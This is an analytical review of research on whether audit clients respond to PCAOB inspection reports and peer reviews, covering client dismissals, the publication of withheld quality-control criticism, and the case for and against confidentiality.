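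The null result attracted attention partly because a similar test of the older, much-criticized peer review system had found that audit firms with better opinions went on to gain more clients. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, examined 1,001 peer reviews from 1997 to 2003. In the year after the review, firms with clean opinions gained an average of 3.5 percent more clients. Firms with an unmodified opinion that mentioned weaknesses lost 0.3 percent, and firms with a modified or adverse opinion lost 6.8 percent. Of the 41 firms in the last group, 12 had a net loss of clients and two had a net gain.

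Hilary and Lennox found no significant connection between peer review opinions and the movement of clients in the 12 months before each opinion. If clients had left firms with bad opinions only because they already knew the firms were bad, some would probably have left during those months too. Firms with good opinions also attracted new clients, who would have known less about those firms from experience than existing clients did.

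They also divided the weaknesses into those a client could have noticed for itself and those it could not. For example, a client can see that its published accounts lack a required disclosure, but it is unlikely to know whether its auditor keeps an up-to-date list of companies in which the staff may not invest. Client movements were related to the hidden weaknesses but not the visible ones, as one would expect if clients were learning from the opinions. This evidence is limited because the sorting was subjective. Also, only 160 of the 1,125 weaknesses counted as visible, so a real reaction to them would have been hard to detect.

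The opinions were also somewhat related to audit quality. The SEC had taken action over misleading accounts against clients of 33 firms in the sample. These firms were less likely to have clean opinions, and their reviewers had reported more weaknesses. Hilary and Lennox could not rule out that the SEC had used the opinions to decide whom to investigate.

Clients responded to these reviews even though the reviewers had a conflict of interest. In 914 of the 1,001 reviews, the reviewer was another audit firm chosen by the firm under review. Reviewers were more lenient toward firms that did not compete with them. A report evidently did not have to come from an independent reviewer to be useful to clients, though the PCAOB may still have gained something by employing its own inspectors.

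The audit firms also behaved as if a bad opinion would hurt them. Lennox and Pittman followed 907 firms from one peer review to the next. After a modified or adverse opinion, 18 of 26 firms (69 percent) switched reviewers, compared with 283 of the other 881 (32 percent). Once PCAOB inspections had begun, firms with bad opinions were also more likely to drop out of peer review. Fear of losing clients is a more likely motive than a feeling that the reviewers had been unfair, because Hilary and Lennox read the letters in which reviewed firms replied to their opinions and found none that disagreed.

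In surveys, however, most users of audits said they paid little attention to peer reviews, according to Löhlein (2016) in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*, a review of 47 studies of the two systems. In one survey, over 90 percent of audit firms doubted that their clients were interested in the reviews. In another, almost two thirds of audit committees did not consider them when recommending an auditor.

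The audit committee survey and the client numbers can be reconciled. Hilary and Lennox cite the survey's finding that 28 percent of audit committees examined peer reviews before choosing a firm. A minority of that size could produce the pattern in the client numbers, because few clients change auditors in any given year. Three quarters of the firms in Hilary and Lennox's sample had no net change in clients.

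### What peer reviews had that PCAOB reports lacked

Lennox and Pittman attribute the contrast to the fact that the PCAOB does not normally publish an overall opinion of the firm or criticism of its quality control.

The evidence for the value of an overall opinion is fairly good. In a regression that included both the number of weaknesses and the type of opinion, firms with a modified or adverse opinion scored 0.182 lower on average than firms with the same number of weaknesses and a better opinion (t = −2.47). This makes sense, because an audit committee has little basis for judging whether three weaknesses is a lot. The reviewer has read the files, presumably knows how serious the weaknesses are, and conveys that judgment through the opinion. However, the estimate is based on only 64 firms, 21 of which had any net change in clients.

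The evidence on quality control is weaker. Lennox and Pittman split the weaknesses by type and found a coefficient of −0.089 (t = −2.54) for criticism of quality control and −0.042 (t = −1.59) for criticism of the work on particular audits. Only the first was significant, and they concluded that clients learned mostly from the criticism the PCAOB withholds. But they did not report a test of the difference between the two coefficients. The difference, calculated from their figures, is only about as large as its standard error, so clients may have cared equally about both types of criticism.

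The two explanations also overlap. Reviewers gave modified opinions partly for serious quality-control problems, and the regressions that split the weaknesses did not control for the type of opinion. Clients of firms with many reported quality-control problems may therefore have been reacting to the unfavorable opinions those firms received. The PCAOB's later releases of withheld criticism allow a more direct test.

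Public companies apparently cared much less about peer reviewers' overall verdicts once the reviews no longer covered audits like their own. From 2004 the peer reviewers stopped looking at audits of public companies, because the PCAOB had taken over that work, but they kept giving the same types of opinion. The coefficient for a modified or adverse opinion then shrank from −0.251 to −0.051, and the coefficient for the number of weaknesses shrank from −0.092 to −0.011.

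Clients may instead have become less responsive to any report on auditors after 2004, for reasons unrelated to the contents. This would weaken Lennox and Pittman's account, because all their PCAOB reports date from 2005 to 2007 and most of the peer reviews that clients responded to were older. Lennox and Pittman did rule out one version of this objection. In the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 103 firms announced that they would stop auditing public companies, and if these were the worst firms, clients had less to gain from telling the remaining ones apart. But peer reviews still predicted client movements when Lennox and Pittman excluded the firms that had quit.

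Löhlein suggests that the three-year gap between inspections of small firms may explain the null result, since a client may see little point in consulting an old report. The gap could well weaken the reaction, but it doesn't explain why clients reacted more to peer reviews, which were also done every three years.

Löhlein cites a survey by Newman and Oliverio in which 76 percent of audit firms with no reported deficiencies wanted the PCAOB to introduce an overall measure of audit quality. These firms stood to benefit from such a measure, but they would have had less reason to want one if their clean reports had already been impressing clients.

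The PCAOB has been wary of scoring audit quality. In June 2020 it began to sort deficient audits into the three classes now used in Part I.A. In the 2020 speech on the PCAOB website, Brown called this a modest effort and stressed that the Board had not tried to assign "a score that could become a shorthand for quality". A score based on a few hand-picked audits would look more precise than it was. Peer reviewers also worked from samples, but they chose from only a few broad categories.

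### What the null result rules out

Lennox and Pittman conclude that clients do not find PCAOB reports informative about auditor quality, but their numbers cannot support a claim that strong.

The difference between firms with no weaknesses and firms with several was 0.113. Dividing this by the t-statistic of 1.73 gives a standard error of 0.065. The 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −0.02 to 0.24, so it includes zero, but near its lower end.

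A small firm that would normally neither gain nor lose a client in a year has a score of zero. If it loses one, its score drops to −ln 2, or −0.69. A gap of 0.113 would therefore arise if about one in six firms with several weaknesses lost a client that it would otherwise have kept. At the top of the interval, the share would be about one in three. The results do not rule out losses on that scale, which a small audit firm would certainly notice.

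By the same arithmetic, the test could easily have missed a reaction. In the peer review data, the gap between clean opinions and unmodified opinions with weaknesses was 0.046, less than half the gap for PCAOB reports. It was just significant (t = 1.97) because the comparison covered 1,918 reviews, against 397 reports in the PCAOB comparison, and had a standard error of 0.023. If clients had reacted to PCAOB reports as strongly as they did to weaknesses in an unmodified peer review, Lennox and Pittman would have had only about a one-in-nine chance of finding a significant difference.

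The regressions similarly give no sign that clients took a weakness less seriously when it came from the PCAOB. The coefficient for the number of weaknesses was −0.054 in PCAOB reports and −0.056 in peer reviews. Only the peer review estimate was significant (t = −2.64), because there were more than three times as many peer reviews as PCAOB reports. The peer review estimate also accounts for the overall opinion, so the two are not perfectly comparable.

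PCAOB reports do predict client losses on another simple test, which Hilary and Lennox had used. It compares firms that gained clients with firms that lost them and ignores those with no change. Among firms whose number of clients changed, 51 of the 99 with several weaknesses had a net loss (52 percent), compared with 45 of the 128 others (35 percent). A difference that large would arise by chance less than two times in 100.

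But the comparison doesn't adjust for firm size, and the largest firms may have been losing clients anyway. The average firm in the sample lost slightly more clients than it gained, yet the average score was slightly positive. Heavy losses at a few very large firms would produce this pattern. Those firms also had the most weaknesses, so the reports probably don't explain all of the raw difference.

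The regressions, which adjust for size, give a smaller effect. For a firm with three weaknesses instead of none, they imply a score about 0.07 lower, with a confidence interval from 0.21 lower to 0.07 higher. The best estimate is a small loss of clients, but no loss is entirely plausible.

A very strong reaction is less consistent with the data. Firms with modified or adverse peer reviews scored 0.261 lower than firms with clean ones, a gap just above the top of the interval for PCAOB reports. This is some evidence that several weaknesses in a PCAOB report did less damage than a modified or adverse peer review. The difference is not surprising, because only 3 percent of peer reviews were modified or adverse, while 27 percent of PCAOB reports listed several weaknesses. A fairer comparison would use the worst 3 percent of PCAOB reports, but that is only about 16 reports, and the PCAOB did not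 rank the firms in a way that would identify them.

### Small firms and old reports

Nearly all the evidence in the study concerns small audit firms. Only ten of the 545 reports were on the Big Four, and half were on firms with three clients or fewer. Because each report counts once, a report on a firm with a single client affects the average as much as a report on Deloitte. The 22 reports on firms with at least 100 clients made up 4 percent of the sample, but those firms had about 88 percent of all clients, based on the average client numbers in Lennox and Pittman and counting a client once for each report on its auditor. So the study provides little evidence about how most public companies, and certainly most large ones, respond to reports on their auditors.

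In 157 reports, the audit firm had only one client, so that client could work out that any weakness concerned its own audit. If clients failed to react only because the PCAOB hides their names, these clients should have reacted. The half of the sample with the smallest firms showed no significant reaction, although most of those clients would have had to find and read the report first.

The reports have also changed. Lennox and Pittman recommended that the PCAOB add an overall evaluation of the firm, its criticism of the firm's quality control, and the number of audits it had sampled at large firms. The PCAOB has adopted only the last recommendation. According to Löhlein, all its reports have included statistical information since 2010. In 2013 it began to cite the auditing standard behind each deficiency, and in 2014 it added the client's industry to reports on the largest firms, according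 to Brown's speech on the PCAOB website.

Now that the PCAOB publishes the sample sizes, newspapers can compare large firms' deficiency rates from year to year and treat them as the overall grade that the PCAOB declines to give. These rates were not available for large firms from 2005 to 2007, so Lennox and Pittman could not test whether clients respond to them.

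## Which clients dismiss their auditors after serious findings

Several researchers followed individual companies and found that clients of small audit firms are more likely to dismiss their auditor after bad findings. A count of each firm's clients can hide these departures, because new clients may replace the ones who left. It is less clear whether the clients learned of the findings from the published report or from the auditor, and some may have left to avoid a careful audit.

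### Serious findings at small audit firms

Abbott, Gunny and Zhang (2013), in *When the PCAOB talks, who listens?*, sorted the reports on small, triennially inspected firms into three grades. A clean report has no findings. A GAAS-deficient report (generally accepted auditing standards) describes poor audit work, such as a skipped test. A GAAP-deficient report (generally accepted accounting principles) is the most serious, because the PCAOB believes the auditor missed a departure from the accounting rules in a client's financial statements.

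Clients of GAAP-deficient auditors were more likely to dismiss them and hire another triennially inspected firm that was not GAAP-deficient. Fees and company growth don't readily explain this choice, because a company that leaves over the fee has no particular reason to avoid GAAP-deficient firms, and one that has outgrown its auditor would normally move to a bigger firm.

The effect was stronger at companies with an independent and expert audit committee, with large outside shareholders, or with more room for conflict between managers and owners. At such companies, people outside management have a reason to want a good audit and often have some influence over who does it. Abbott and colleagues see dropping a discredited auditor as a signal to investors that the company wants its accounts checked properly.

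They also checked whether companies used a bad report opportunistically, either to get a lower fee the following year or to avoid a "going concern" warning, in which the auditor expresses doubt that the company can stay in business. They found no evidence of either.

However, well-run companies may drop poor auditors sooner than other companies do, even without inspection reports. An expert audit committee may notice that its auditor misses errors long before the PCAOB publishes a report. A company that has to correct its accounts after an inspection also has a reason to change auditors, even if nobody on its board reads the report.

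### Clients who leave and auditors who quit

An audit firm can also lose a client by resigning. Research by Brian Daugherty of the University of Wisconsin and co-authors, as reported by Compliance Week, found that both dismissals and resignations at triennially inspected firms were more common after a report that identified deficiencies. Some of the firms stopped auditing public companies.

A small firm may resign because it expects the next inspection to cost more than the client pays. The client then has to find another auditor whether or not it was satisfied, so its departure is not evidence of what it thought of the inspection report. Dismissals are better evidence, but some of the dismissed firms may already have been winding down their public-company work, which would have given clients a reason to leave before the firm resigned.

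The smallest audit firms, typically with a single public client, lost clients at the highest rate. Only 12 percent of the companies that left a firm with a deficient report went to another firm with one. Most of the others chose a small firm with a clean report or no published report yet.

Whether 12 percent is low depends on how many of the available firms had a report. In Lennox and Pittman's sample, slightly more than half of the reports listed a weakness. If half of the available firms had a report, companies choosing at random would have picked a firm with a reported weakness about a quarter of the time, and 12 percent would suggest that they were avoiding such firms. If only a quarter had a report, random choice would produce about 13 percent.

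### Clients who can recognize their own audit

Because the PCAOB withholds client names, Swanquist (2014), in *Client Responses to Non-Compliant Audits*, looked for auditors whose clients had all been inspected. This let Swanquist use reports from 2005 to 2012 to sort companies by whether their own audit had passed.

On average, clients were nearly twice as likely to dismiss deficient auditors as other auditors, but most clients may still have kept a deficient auditor. If 10 percent of companies normally dismiss their auditor in a given year, doubling that rate would leave 80 percent with an auditor whose work on their own accounts the PCAOB found inadequate.

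Swanquist found no evidence that the reaction had weakened since the first inspections or that the findings affected fees. A larger sample provided some evidence that the smallest firms, with a large share of their clients inspected, suffered most.

Audits with higher fees and more "human capital" were more likely to pass inspection, which suggests that the findings reflected real differences in the work. Companies with deficient audits therefore tended to pay less, and companies that shop for a cheap audit may change auditors more often whatever the inspectors find. This could explain some of the difference in dismissal rates.

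### Hearing it from the auditor

A client may learn of serious deficiencies in its audit from the inspection report or from its auditor. When an audit firm has only one client, it is hard to tell which source the client relied on. At a large firm, a client cannot tell from the report alone whether it is the company labeled "Issuer A," so if the affected client in particular reacts, it must have learned of the findings another way.

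*The impact of the PCAOB individual engagement inspection process* (Aobdia, 2018) measures client reactions using confidential PCAOB data that show which audits the PCAOB inspected and which of those had a Part I finding. Companies were more likely to switch auditors if their own audit had a finding, and less likely to if it passed. The strength of the reaction depended on the auditor's size.

Both groups had access to the same public reports, so the most natural explanation is that auditors told their clients the results. But the companies may also have differed in other ways. Using the same kind of data, Aobdia found in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* that a restatement raised the probability of a Part I finding by 11 percentage points, compared with an average probability of 27 percent. Some companies may have changed auditors because their accounts were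 wrong, whatever they knew about the inspection.

Audit firms also put more effort into the inspected audit after a finding, and into other audits by the same office or partner. They reduced their effort after a pass, and the quality of the client's financial reporting fell. Clients who stayed because of a good result may therefore have received a worse audit the next year.

The PCAOB itself is not allowed to tell an audit committee that it faulted the company's audit, according to Davis Polk's *The PCAOB Urges Audit Committees to Ask Auditors Tough Questions*, a law firm's note on the PCAOB's 2012 advice. But it routinely gives the SEC this information for named companies, as Cooley's *PCAOB Issues Advice to Audit Committees about the PCAOB Inspection Process* points out, so the SEC may know more about an audit than the committee that oversees it.

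The industry now recommends more openness. The Center for Audit Quality's *Discussions with Audit Committees About Inspection Findings and Quality Control Matters* (2019) encourages auditors to tell the audit committee promptly when the PCAOB selects its company's audit, and to update it on the inspection's progress until the final report comes out. It also encourages them to pass on any suggestion by the inspectors that the opinion lacked support or that the accounts may contain a material error. But the guidance is voluntary and came out after most of the inspections in these studies.

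Acito, Hogan and Mergenthaler (2018), in *The Effects of PCAOB Inspections on Auditor-Client Relationships*, come closer to testing whether clients use the public text. They identified the areas of accounting in which the PCAOB had faulted each Big Four firm, then used each client's documents to measure how important those areas were to it. An airline with many leased aircraft, for example, would be highly exposed if inspectors had criticized its auditor's work on leases.

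Only smaller clients were more likely to change auditors when their exposure was high compared with what it would have been at the other large firms. Clients that moved from one Big Four firm to another tended to choose one that lowered their exposure. A company could work out its exposure from the published reports without knowing whether inspectors had looked at its own audit. But its auditor may have raised the subject, since the Center for Audit Quality also encourages firms to discuss findings from other audits that resemble the client's. That would explain how a client learned about problems at its present auditor, but it is more likely to have learned about a rival's weaknesses from public reports or the rival's reputation.

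### Auditors who dispute the findings

Abbott, Buslepp and Notbohm (2018), in *The audit market effects of disputing a GAAP-deficient PCAOB inspection report*, studied 113 GAAP-deficient reports on 100 auditors with 805 clients. Auditors who disputed the findings in their reply were less likely to lose a client whose audit committee included someone with accounting expertise.

Expert committees were more likely to dismiss GAAP-deficient auditors in the 2013 study, but here they were more forgiving. Both results would make sense if experts can judge the substance of a dispute, since they would give weight to a serious finding and also recognize a good answer to it. A committee without an accountant may be unable to tell a good answer from an excuse.

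Auditors chose whether to dispute a finding, and those with the best case were presumably the most likely to do so. An expert committee might have recognized that the auditor had a good case without reading the reply. A GAAP-deficient report also criticizes accounts that the client's managers prepared, so that client may have sided with the auditor from the start. But that can't fully explain the result if, as seems likely, the inspectors had not questioned the accounts of most of the 805 companies.

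According to Davis Polk's summary, the PCAOB warned audit committees in 2012 to be skeptical of auditors who describe a finding as a mere lack of documentation or a difference of judgment, because the PCAOB has already considered and rejected those arguments. Accounting experts on audit committees apparently don't always defer to the PCAOB on this.

### Companies that may have something to hide

A company that deliberately misstates its accounts might also read its auditor's inspection report closely, but for reasons other than finding a better auditor. In *Essays on the Value of Audit Quality and Auditor Transparency for Clients*, Erinc (2021) studied 597 companies that faced class-action lawsuits over alleged misreporting between 2005 and 2018. To exclude frivolous cases, Erinc kept only lawsuits that survived a motion to dismiss. Most such cases settle without an admission of guilt, so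 the misconduct remains an allegation.

Erinc used software to compare the text of each complaint with the latest inspection report on the company's auditor. The software scored each pair's similarity from 0 to 1 based on the words they shared, giving little weight to words found in nearly all the documents. Erinc then subtracted the average score for the reports on other audit firms. For example, a company accused of recording sales too early would tend to get a high result if inspectors had criticized its auditor's revenue work more than other auditors'.

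Companies with high results were more likely to dismiss their auditor. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, raised the probability of dismissal by 3 percentage points in a sample where only about 4 percent of companies dismissed their auditor in a year. They were, if anything, less likely to dismiss auditors with a high overall deficiency rate. Erinc concluded that they did not mind a poor auditor but worried about findings close to their own misconduct, because the auditor or the PCAOB would now look harder at that area.

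Their choice of new auditor gives this some support. Of the 55 companies that switched, 48 had a Big Four auditor before and 34 afterwards. Some of the others may have moved to a firm that the PCAOB inspects only every third year. This could appeal to a company with something to hide, because Abbott and Buslepp (2021), in *The impact of the PCAOB triennial inspection process*, found that such firms put less effort into audits in the years between inspections. In the 34 cases where Erinc could compare the old and new auditors, the new ones had deficiencies in 37 percent of inspected audits, compared with 32 percent for the old ones.

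The evidence that companies switched auditors to escape the overlap between their alleged misconduct and the inspection findings is weaker. In those same 34 cases, the overlap hardly fell after the switch. Erinc suggests that this is because the companies had too few large firms to choose from.

The study also has no comparison group of honest companies. An honest audit committee with difficult revenue accounting would care more about findings on revenue than about the overall deficiency rate too. Acito and colleagues found a similar pattern among Big Four clients generally, few of which could have been committing fraud.

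Erinc tried to address this by dividing the companies by how long their chief financial officer (CFO) had been in the job, on the theory that long-serving CFOs have more power over the audit committee. The coefficient for overlap was 15.4 (p = 0.05) for the long-serving group and 3.5 (p = 0.77) for the others. This is not clear evidence of a contrast, because both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them is smaller than its standard error.

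In a sample of companies that were sued, the lawsuit came an average of 844 days after the alleged misconduct began. It came about 207 days later for companies that changed auditors than for similar companies that did not. Changing auditors may have delayed discovery, or companies that were good at concealment may also have been more likely to change auditors. Because the sample excludes companies that were never sued, it cannot show whether changing auditors helped any company avoid a lawsuit entirely.

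Some companies probably use inspection reports to avoid scrutiny, but Erinc's data don't show how many. This probably doesn't explain most dismissals of small auditors, because Abbott, Gunny and Zhang found that strong audit committees and large outside shareholders made those dismissals more common. If managers had been trying to avoid scrutiny, strong oversight should have made them rarer.

### Why the count of clients showed so little

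The later studies concentrate on more serious findings. This only partly explains why Lennox and Pittman found no reliable reaction, because they found none even to reports that revealed accounting errors.

Client-level data show departures and arrivals that can cancel out in firm-level totals, and they let researchers account for each company's circumstances. They also provide far more observations, such as 805 clients instead of 113 reports, but clients of the same auditor react to the same report, so they provide less evidence than 805 independent observations would. Not all firm-level studies agree with Lennox and Pittman either. Erinc cites a 2013 paper by Gunny and Zhang that found auditors lost market share after bad inspections.

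The size of the audit firm probably matters more. Suppose each client normally has a 10 percent chance of dismissing its auditor within a year, and a bad report raises that to 20 percent. The expected score on Lennox and Pittman's scale then falls by only 0.07 at a firm with one client, but by about 0.42 at a firm with ten clients who decide independently, because the larger firm has more clients to lose.

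The null result and the near doubling can both be right. Lennox and Pittman's data are compatible with a gap of up to about 0.24 on this scale. Lennox and Pittman would probably have noticed if dismissals had doubled at all small and medium-sized firms, but they could easily have missed a doubling limited to firms with one or two clients, which is the pattern Swanquist's results suggest.

Large companies have fewer auditors to switch to after a bad inspection report. Daugherty told Compliance Week that a large multinational is effectively limited to the Big Four or another large firm, and that the big firms were keeping their clients. The alternatives may have similar inspection reports, or may already sell the company consulting services that would compromise their independence as auditors.

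In a second essay, Erinc and Angela Pettinicchio used 42,495 annual observations of American companies from 2005 to 2018 to estimate what companies look for in an auditor. Their model compares the auditor each company chose with the others it could have chosen, using estimates of the fees those others would have charged. When a Big Four firm's inspection results improved by one standard deviation, a company became about 2 percent more likely to choose it. Fees and how long the company had already been with its auditor mattered more.

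Companies of below-median size seemed to prefer audit firms with better inspection results, while larger companies seemed to prefer firms with worse ones. A lack of alternatives would explain why large companies ignored the results, but not why they preferred worse ones. One possible reason is that large companies are harder to audit, so a firm that audits many of them receives more findings. Erinc and Pettinicchio describe this part of their work as preliminary.

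Large companies may react to the reports while keeping their auditor. Acito and colleagues found that Big Four clients with high exposure to their auditor's deficiencies paid higher fees, though less so if they had more bargaining power. If the higher fees paid for more testing in the areas the inspectors had criticized, the findings changed those audits even though the clients stayed.

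## What happens when withheld quality-control criticism is published

Lennox and Pittman suspected that clients ignored PCAOB reports partly because the PCAOB withheld most of its criticism of audit firms' quality control. The PCAOB publishes that criticism if a firm doesn't fix the problem in time, so researchers can check whether clients respond. Firms with published criticism have lost clients, but much of the loss seems to have come before publication.

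### What the extra pages contain

In October 2011 the PCAOB released Part II criticism of a large audit firm for the first time. CFO reported that the board reissued its 2008 report on Deloitte with nine new pages, which covered inspections at 18 offices between March and November 2007. Inspectors had found that Deloitte's auditors too often relied on the views of clients' managers as their main evidence, and suspected that the firm's culture tolerated this. They also had concerns about how the firm audited income taxes and reviewed the work of specialists.

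The newly published Part II also added cases. Aobdia (2016), in *Does the Organization and Culture of the Largest Audit Firms*, reproduces a passage on management estimates, such as forecasts of future profits. Part I had described seven audits with weak testing of estimates, and Part II added eight, so readers of the original report had seen only about half the cases. Two of those eight audits had already appeared in Part I, but for problems with other estimates.

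Aobdia also quotes Part II of the report on BDO's 2012 inspection, which dealt with the firm's own checks on its audits. PCAOB inspectors examined three audits that BDO's internal inspectors had already reviewed and found six serious deficiencies that BDO's reviewers had missed in areas they had looked at. BDO's checks had some value, since the firm had rated two of the three audits unsatisfactory. But the limits of those checks matter for every audit the firm does, and a client could hardly have discovered them on its own.

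Other criticism has little to do with the findings in Part I.A. Deloitte regularly checks whether a sample of its staff have reported their financial relationships, which the firm needs to know to keep its auditors independent of clients. The PCAOB criticized the results after four inspections in a row. The table combines figures from Thomson Reuters and from Flook and Ho, in *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte for the Same Quality Control Problems*.

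| Inspection of Deloitte | Partners and principals with unreported relationships | Managing directors and managers with unreported relationships | Part I.A deficiency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26% | 38% | 12% |
| 2019 | 34% | 29% | 10% |
| 2020 | 25% | 39% | 4% |
| 2021 | 20% | 33% | 13% |

Deloitte had its lowest deficiency rate in 2020, the same year its managers had their worst reporting record, so a reader could not have guessed the contents of Part II from the published deficiency rate. These figures do not show that Deloitte's auditors had conflicts of interest, because an unreported relationship need not involve an audit client.

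### Late news with two messages

The PCAOB released the criticism from Deloitte's 2021 inspection on February 3, 2025, along with criticism of Grant Thornton and nine other firms. For those nine, the releases came 27 to 35 months after the original reports, with a median of 31 months, based on the report dates listed by Thomson Reuters.

The law gives firms 12 months to fix the problems, which is less than half of that wait. The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) describes the steps that take up the rest. The staff evaluate what the firm has done and make a recommendation, and the Board decides. The firm then has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review, which is also confidential. Until this process ends, readers learn almost nothing from the lack of a release, because the firm may have had no criticism, it may have fixed the problem, or the PCAOB may still be deciding.

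Clients learn from a release about the original weakness and that the Board judged the firm had done too little about it. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, which accompanied the Deloitte release, warns readers not to take this judgment too broadly. The judgment covers only the firm's progress on those criticisms during those 12 months. It does not compare the firm with others or account for later improvements.

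The judgment also depends partly on effort. PCAOB staff ask whether the firm made a well-designed change that addresses the criticism, whether the change was in place by the deadline, and whether it works or seems likely to. A firm that made a strong effort can pass even if inspectors keep finding the same type of deficiency, though the staff expect more when a criticism comes up year after year.

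A client that leaves its auditor after a release may therefore be worried about the quality-control weakness itself, or that the audit firm's managers did not take their regulator seriously enough. Studies of releases can't easily separate these two concerns.

### When the clients left

Albert Nagy (2014) found that audit firms lost market share after the PCAOB published its Part II criticism of them. This suggested that clients had learned something new and that the PCAOB had been withholding the part of its reports that clients cared about most.

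Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, re-examined this result using difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in market share at firms with a release and subtracts the change at comparable firms without one. If the first group's share falls by 3 percent and the second group's by 1 percent, the estimated effect of the release is a 2 percent fall. The subtraction removes changes common to both groups, such as a general drift of clients toward larger auditors.

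The method assumes that the two groups' market shares would have changed in the same way without the releases. That is doubtful here, because a firm that can't fix its quality control may already be in decline. Suppose a firm loses 3 percent of its share every year, both before and after its release, while comparable firms lose 1 percent. The method would still attribute a 2 percent loss to the release, though nothing changed when it came out. Buslepp and colleagues therefore controlled for each firm's change in market share in the previous year, and with that control they found no evidence that clients reacted to the release.

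They did find that firms the PCAOB had criticized lost market share before the withheld criticism was published. Firms criticized for poor audit performance lost it after Part I came out, and firms criticized for poor management lost it after their 12 months to fix the problems had ended.

The two studies agree that firms with released criticism tend to shrink, and they differ mainly on when the decline starts. Buslepp and colleagues have the better case on timing, since a decline that had already begun could produce Nagy's result. They also conclude that clients already knew what was in Part II, which is harder to establish. Clients could have left after Part I without inside knowledge, because criticism of audit performance usually grows out of deficient audits, and Part I describes many of those. The losses at badly managed firms are more suggestive of inside knowledge, since Part I has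 little on management and some auditors may have told their clients that the Board was dissatisfied. But bad management can also drive clients away directly, through late work or frequent changes of staff.

Some firms may also have lost market share because they were giving up public-company audits, not because clients chose to leave. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* covers 158 releases from 2004 to 2012. Among small American firms, the number of published quality-control deficiencies was related to whether the firm gave up its PCAOB registration, which it needs to audit public companies. Most dismissals and most resignations came within a year of the release.

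Aobdia's 2016 study gives some support to the idea that clients react to criticism they cannot read. As a research fellow at the PCAOB, Aobdia had access to the confidential Part II findings on the eight largest American audit firms. He scored each firm from 0 to 8 by the number of areas with problems, such as the attitude of its leaders, its management of partners, and the training and methods it gave its auditors. Each additional problem area was associated with about 8 percent higher odds that a client would change auditors. Most of these findings were not public, so the clients either heard about the problems privately, noticed the results in their own audits, or left for some other reason. The estimate is less certain than the sample of 25,675 observations suggests, because the observations come from eight firms over about ten years and so reflect at most 80 or so different Part IIs.

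### Changed accounts at Deloitte's clients

A Part II report can also affect clients that keep their auditor. In *Do Income Tax-Related Deficiencies in Publicly Disclosed PCAOB Part II Reports*, Drake, Goldman and Lusch (2016) examined the tax accounts of Deloitte's clients after the PCAOB criticized how the firm audited income taxes.

These accounts depend heavily on judgment. A company with past losses can often use them to reduce future taxes, and it records the expected saving as an asset. If it may not earn enough to use the whole saving, it has to deduct a "valuation allowance" from this asset. Raising the allowance from $20 million to $30 million normally reduces reported profit by $10 million, so managers may be tempted to keep it low. Companies also hold a reserve for tax benefits they have claimed but may lose if the authorities object.

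Deloitte's clients increased both the allowance and the reserve. In later periods, their figures were not significantly different from those of companies with other annually inspected auditors. Drake and colleagues attribute the increases to closer scrutiny by Deloitte, and the later figures to changes the firm made to its quality control after failing to satisfy the PCAOB.

This is good evidence that the PCAOB had identified a real weakness, because the weakness was large enough to affect companies' published figures. It doesn't show that the companies learned anything from Part II, since an auditor under pressure from its regulator would have asked for larger allowances even if no client had read the report. The study also can't show how much of that pressure came from publication rather than the Board's private demands.

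### The KPMG release of 2019

On January 25, 2019, the PCAOB published quality-control criticism from two reports on KPMG dated October 2015 and November 2016. Mullinnix, Cao and colleagues, who presented a study of this release at a 2023 accounting conference, found no sign that KPMG's audits had differed significantly in quality from those of the other Big Four firms during the period the PCAOB criticized. KPMG nevertheless faced a higher risk of losing clients to other firms. The clients that stayed had higher audit costs, probably because KPMG was spending money on fixing its quality controls.

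Clients had other reasons to be unhappy with KPMG by then, including the scandal over its use of the PCAOB's confidential inspection lists. NASBA's *PCAOB Makes KPMG Criticisms Public* quotes KPMG as saying that people involved in this misconduct had led its efforts to fix the quality-control problems for much of the relevant time. A study of one firm cannot separate the effect of the release from that of the scandal.

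The higher costs at KPMG may not be typical of large firms either. Doctoral research found that audit fees fell and audit quality rose after Part II reports came out, and it attributed the lower fees to damaged reputations. *No news is bad news* (2018) examines the same question.

### Arguments for keeping the criticism private

Supporters of confidentiality can argue that it makes firms more open with their regulator. The PCAOB wants to hear early what went wrong and how the firm intends to fix it. It expects annually inspected firms to submit a preliminary plan within 60 days of a critical report and encourages other firms to do so within six months. According to the PCAOB, firms sent its staff an average of two draft responses for comment in 2024. If the criticism were certain to become public, a firm might have its lawyers work on the wording before it tried to find the cause.

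This is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. The firms that Hilary and Lennox studied did not dispute their published peer reviews, but they had mostly chosen their own reviewers and might have been less willing to accept criticism from a government-backed inspector.

The other argument for withholding criticism is that a firm works harder to fix its problems if doing so keeps the criticism private. In 2024 the Board ruled on 101 reports and was satisfied with the firm's fixes for every criticism in about 66 percent of them. Many of those firms might have fixed their problems anyway, and the figure depends on how strict the Board is.

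Fixing quality-control problems does seem to matter. In Aobdia's data, clients of firms that had fixed more of their problems were less likely to restate their accounts, and the firms had fewer Part I findings the next year. The link with restatements is better evidence, because the PCAOB considers later inspections when it decides whether a problem is fixed, which partly explains the drop in Part I findings. The published version of the study, *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms’ Quality Control System Deficiencies*, also concludes that failing to fix the problems harms audit quality.

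However, the threat of publication doesn't always work. The PCAOB faulted Deloitte for the same problem after each inspection from 2018 to 2021. Over the same years, it repeatedly faulted Grant Thornton for how the firm tested clients' controls and supervised audits. Deloitte's figures for partners improved after 2019, so the firm may have been making progress, but too slowly for the Board. But a firm probably has less to fear from publication once the same criticism has been published three times.

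### Arguments for publishing it

Clients and investors can't act on a weakness they don't know about, and the weaknesses described in Part II seem to be more than technicalities. Aobdia found that clients of firms with longer Part IIs were more likely to restate their accounts. This result again comes from only eight firms, but the evidence from the Deloitte tax accounts is consistent with it.

Confidentiality also affects ordinary shareholders more than audit committees, because shareholders can't ask the auditor about unpublished quality-control findings. CLS Blue Sky Blog urged committees to ask, and Mondaq reports that committee chairs see open discussion of such findings as a sign that a firm is committed to improving. Buslepp and colleagues worried about this kind of imbalance and suggested that the PCAOB look for ways to make the information more timely.

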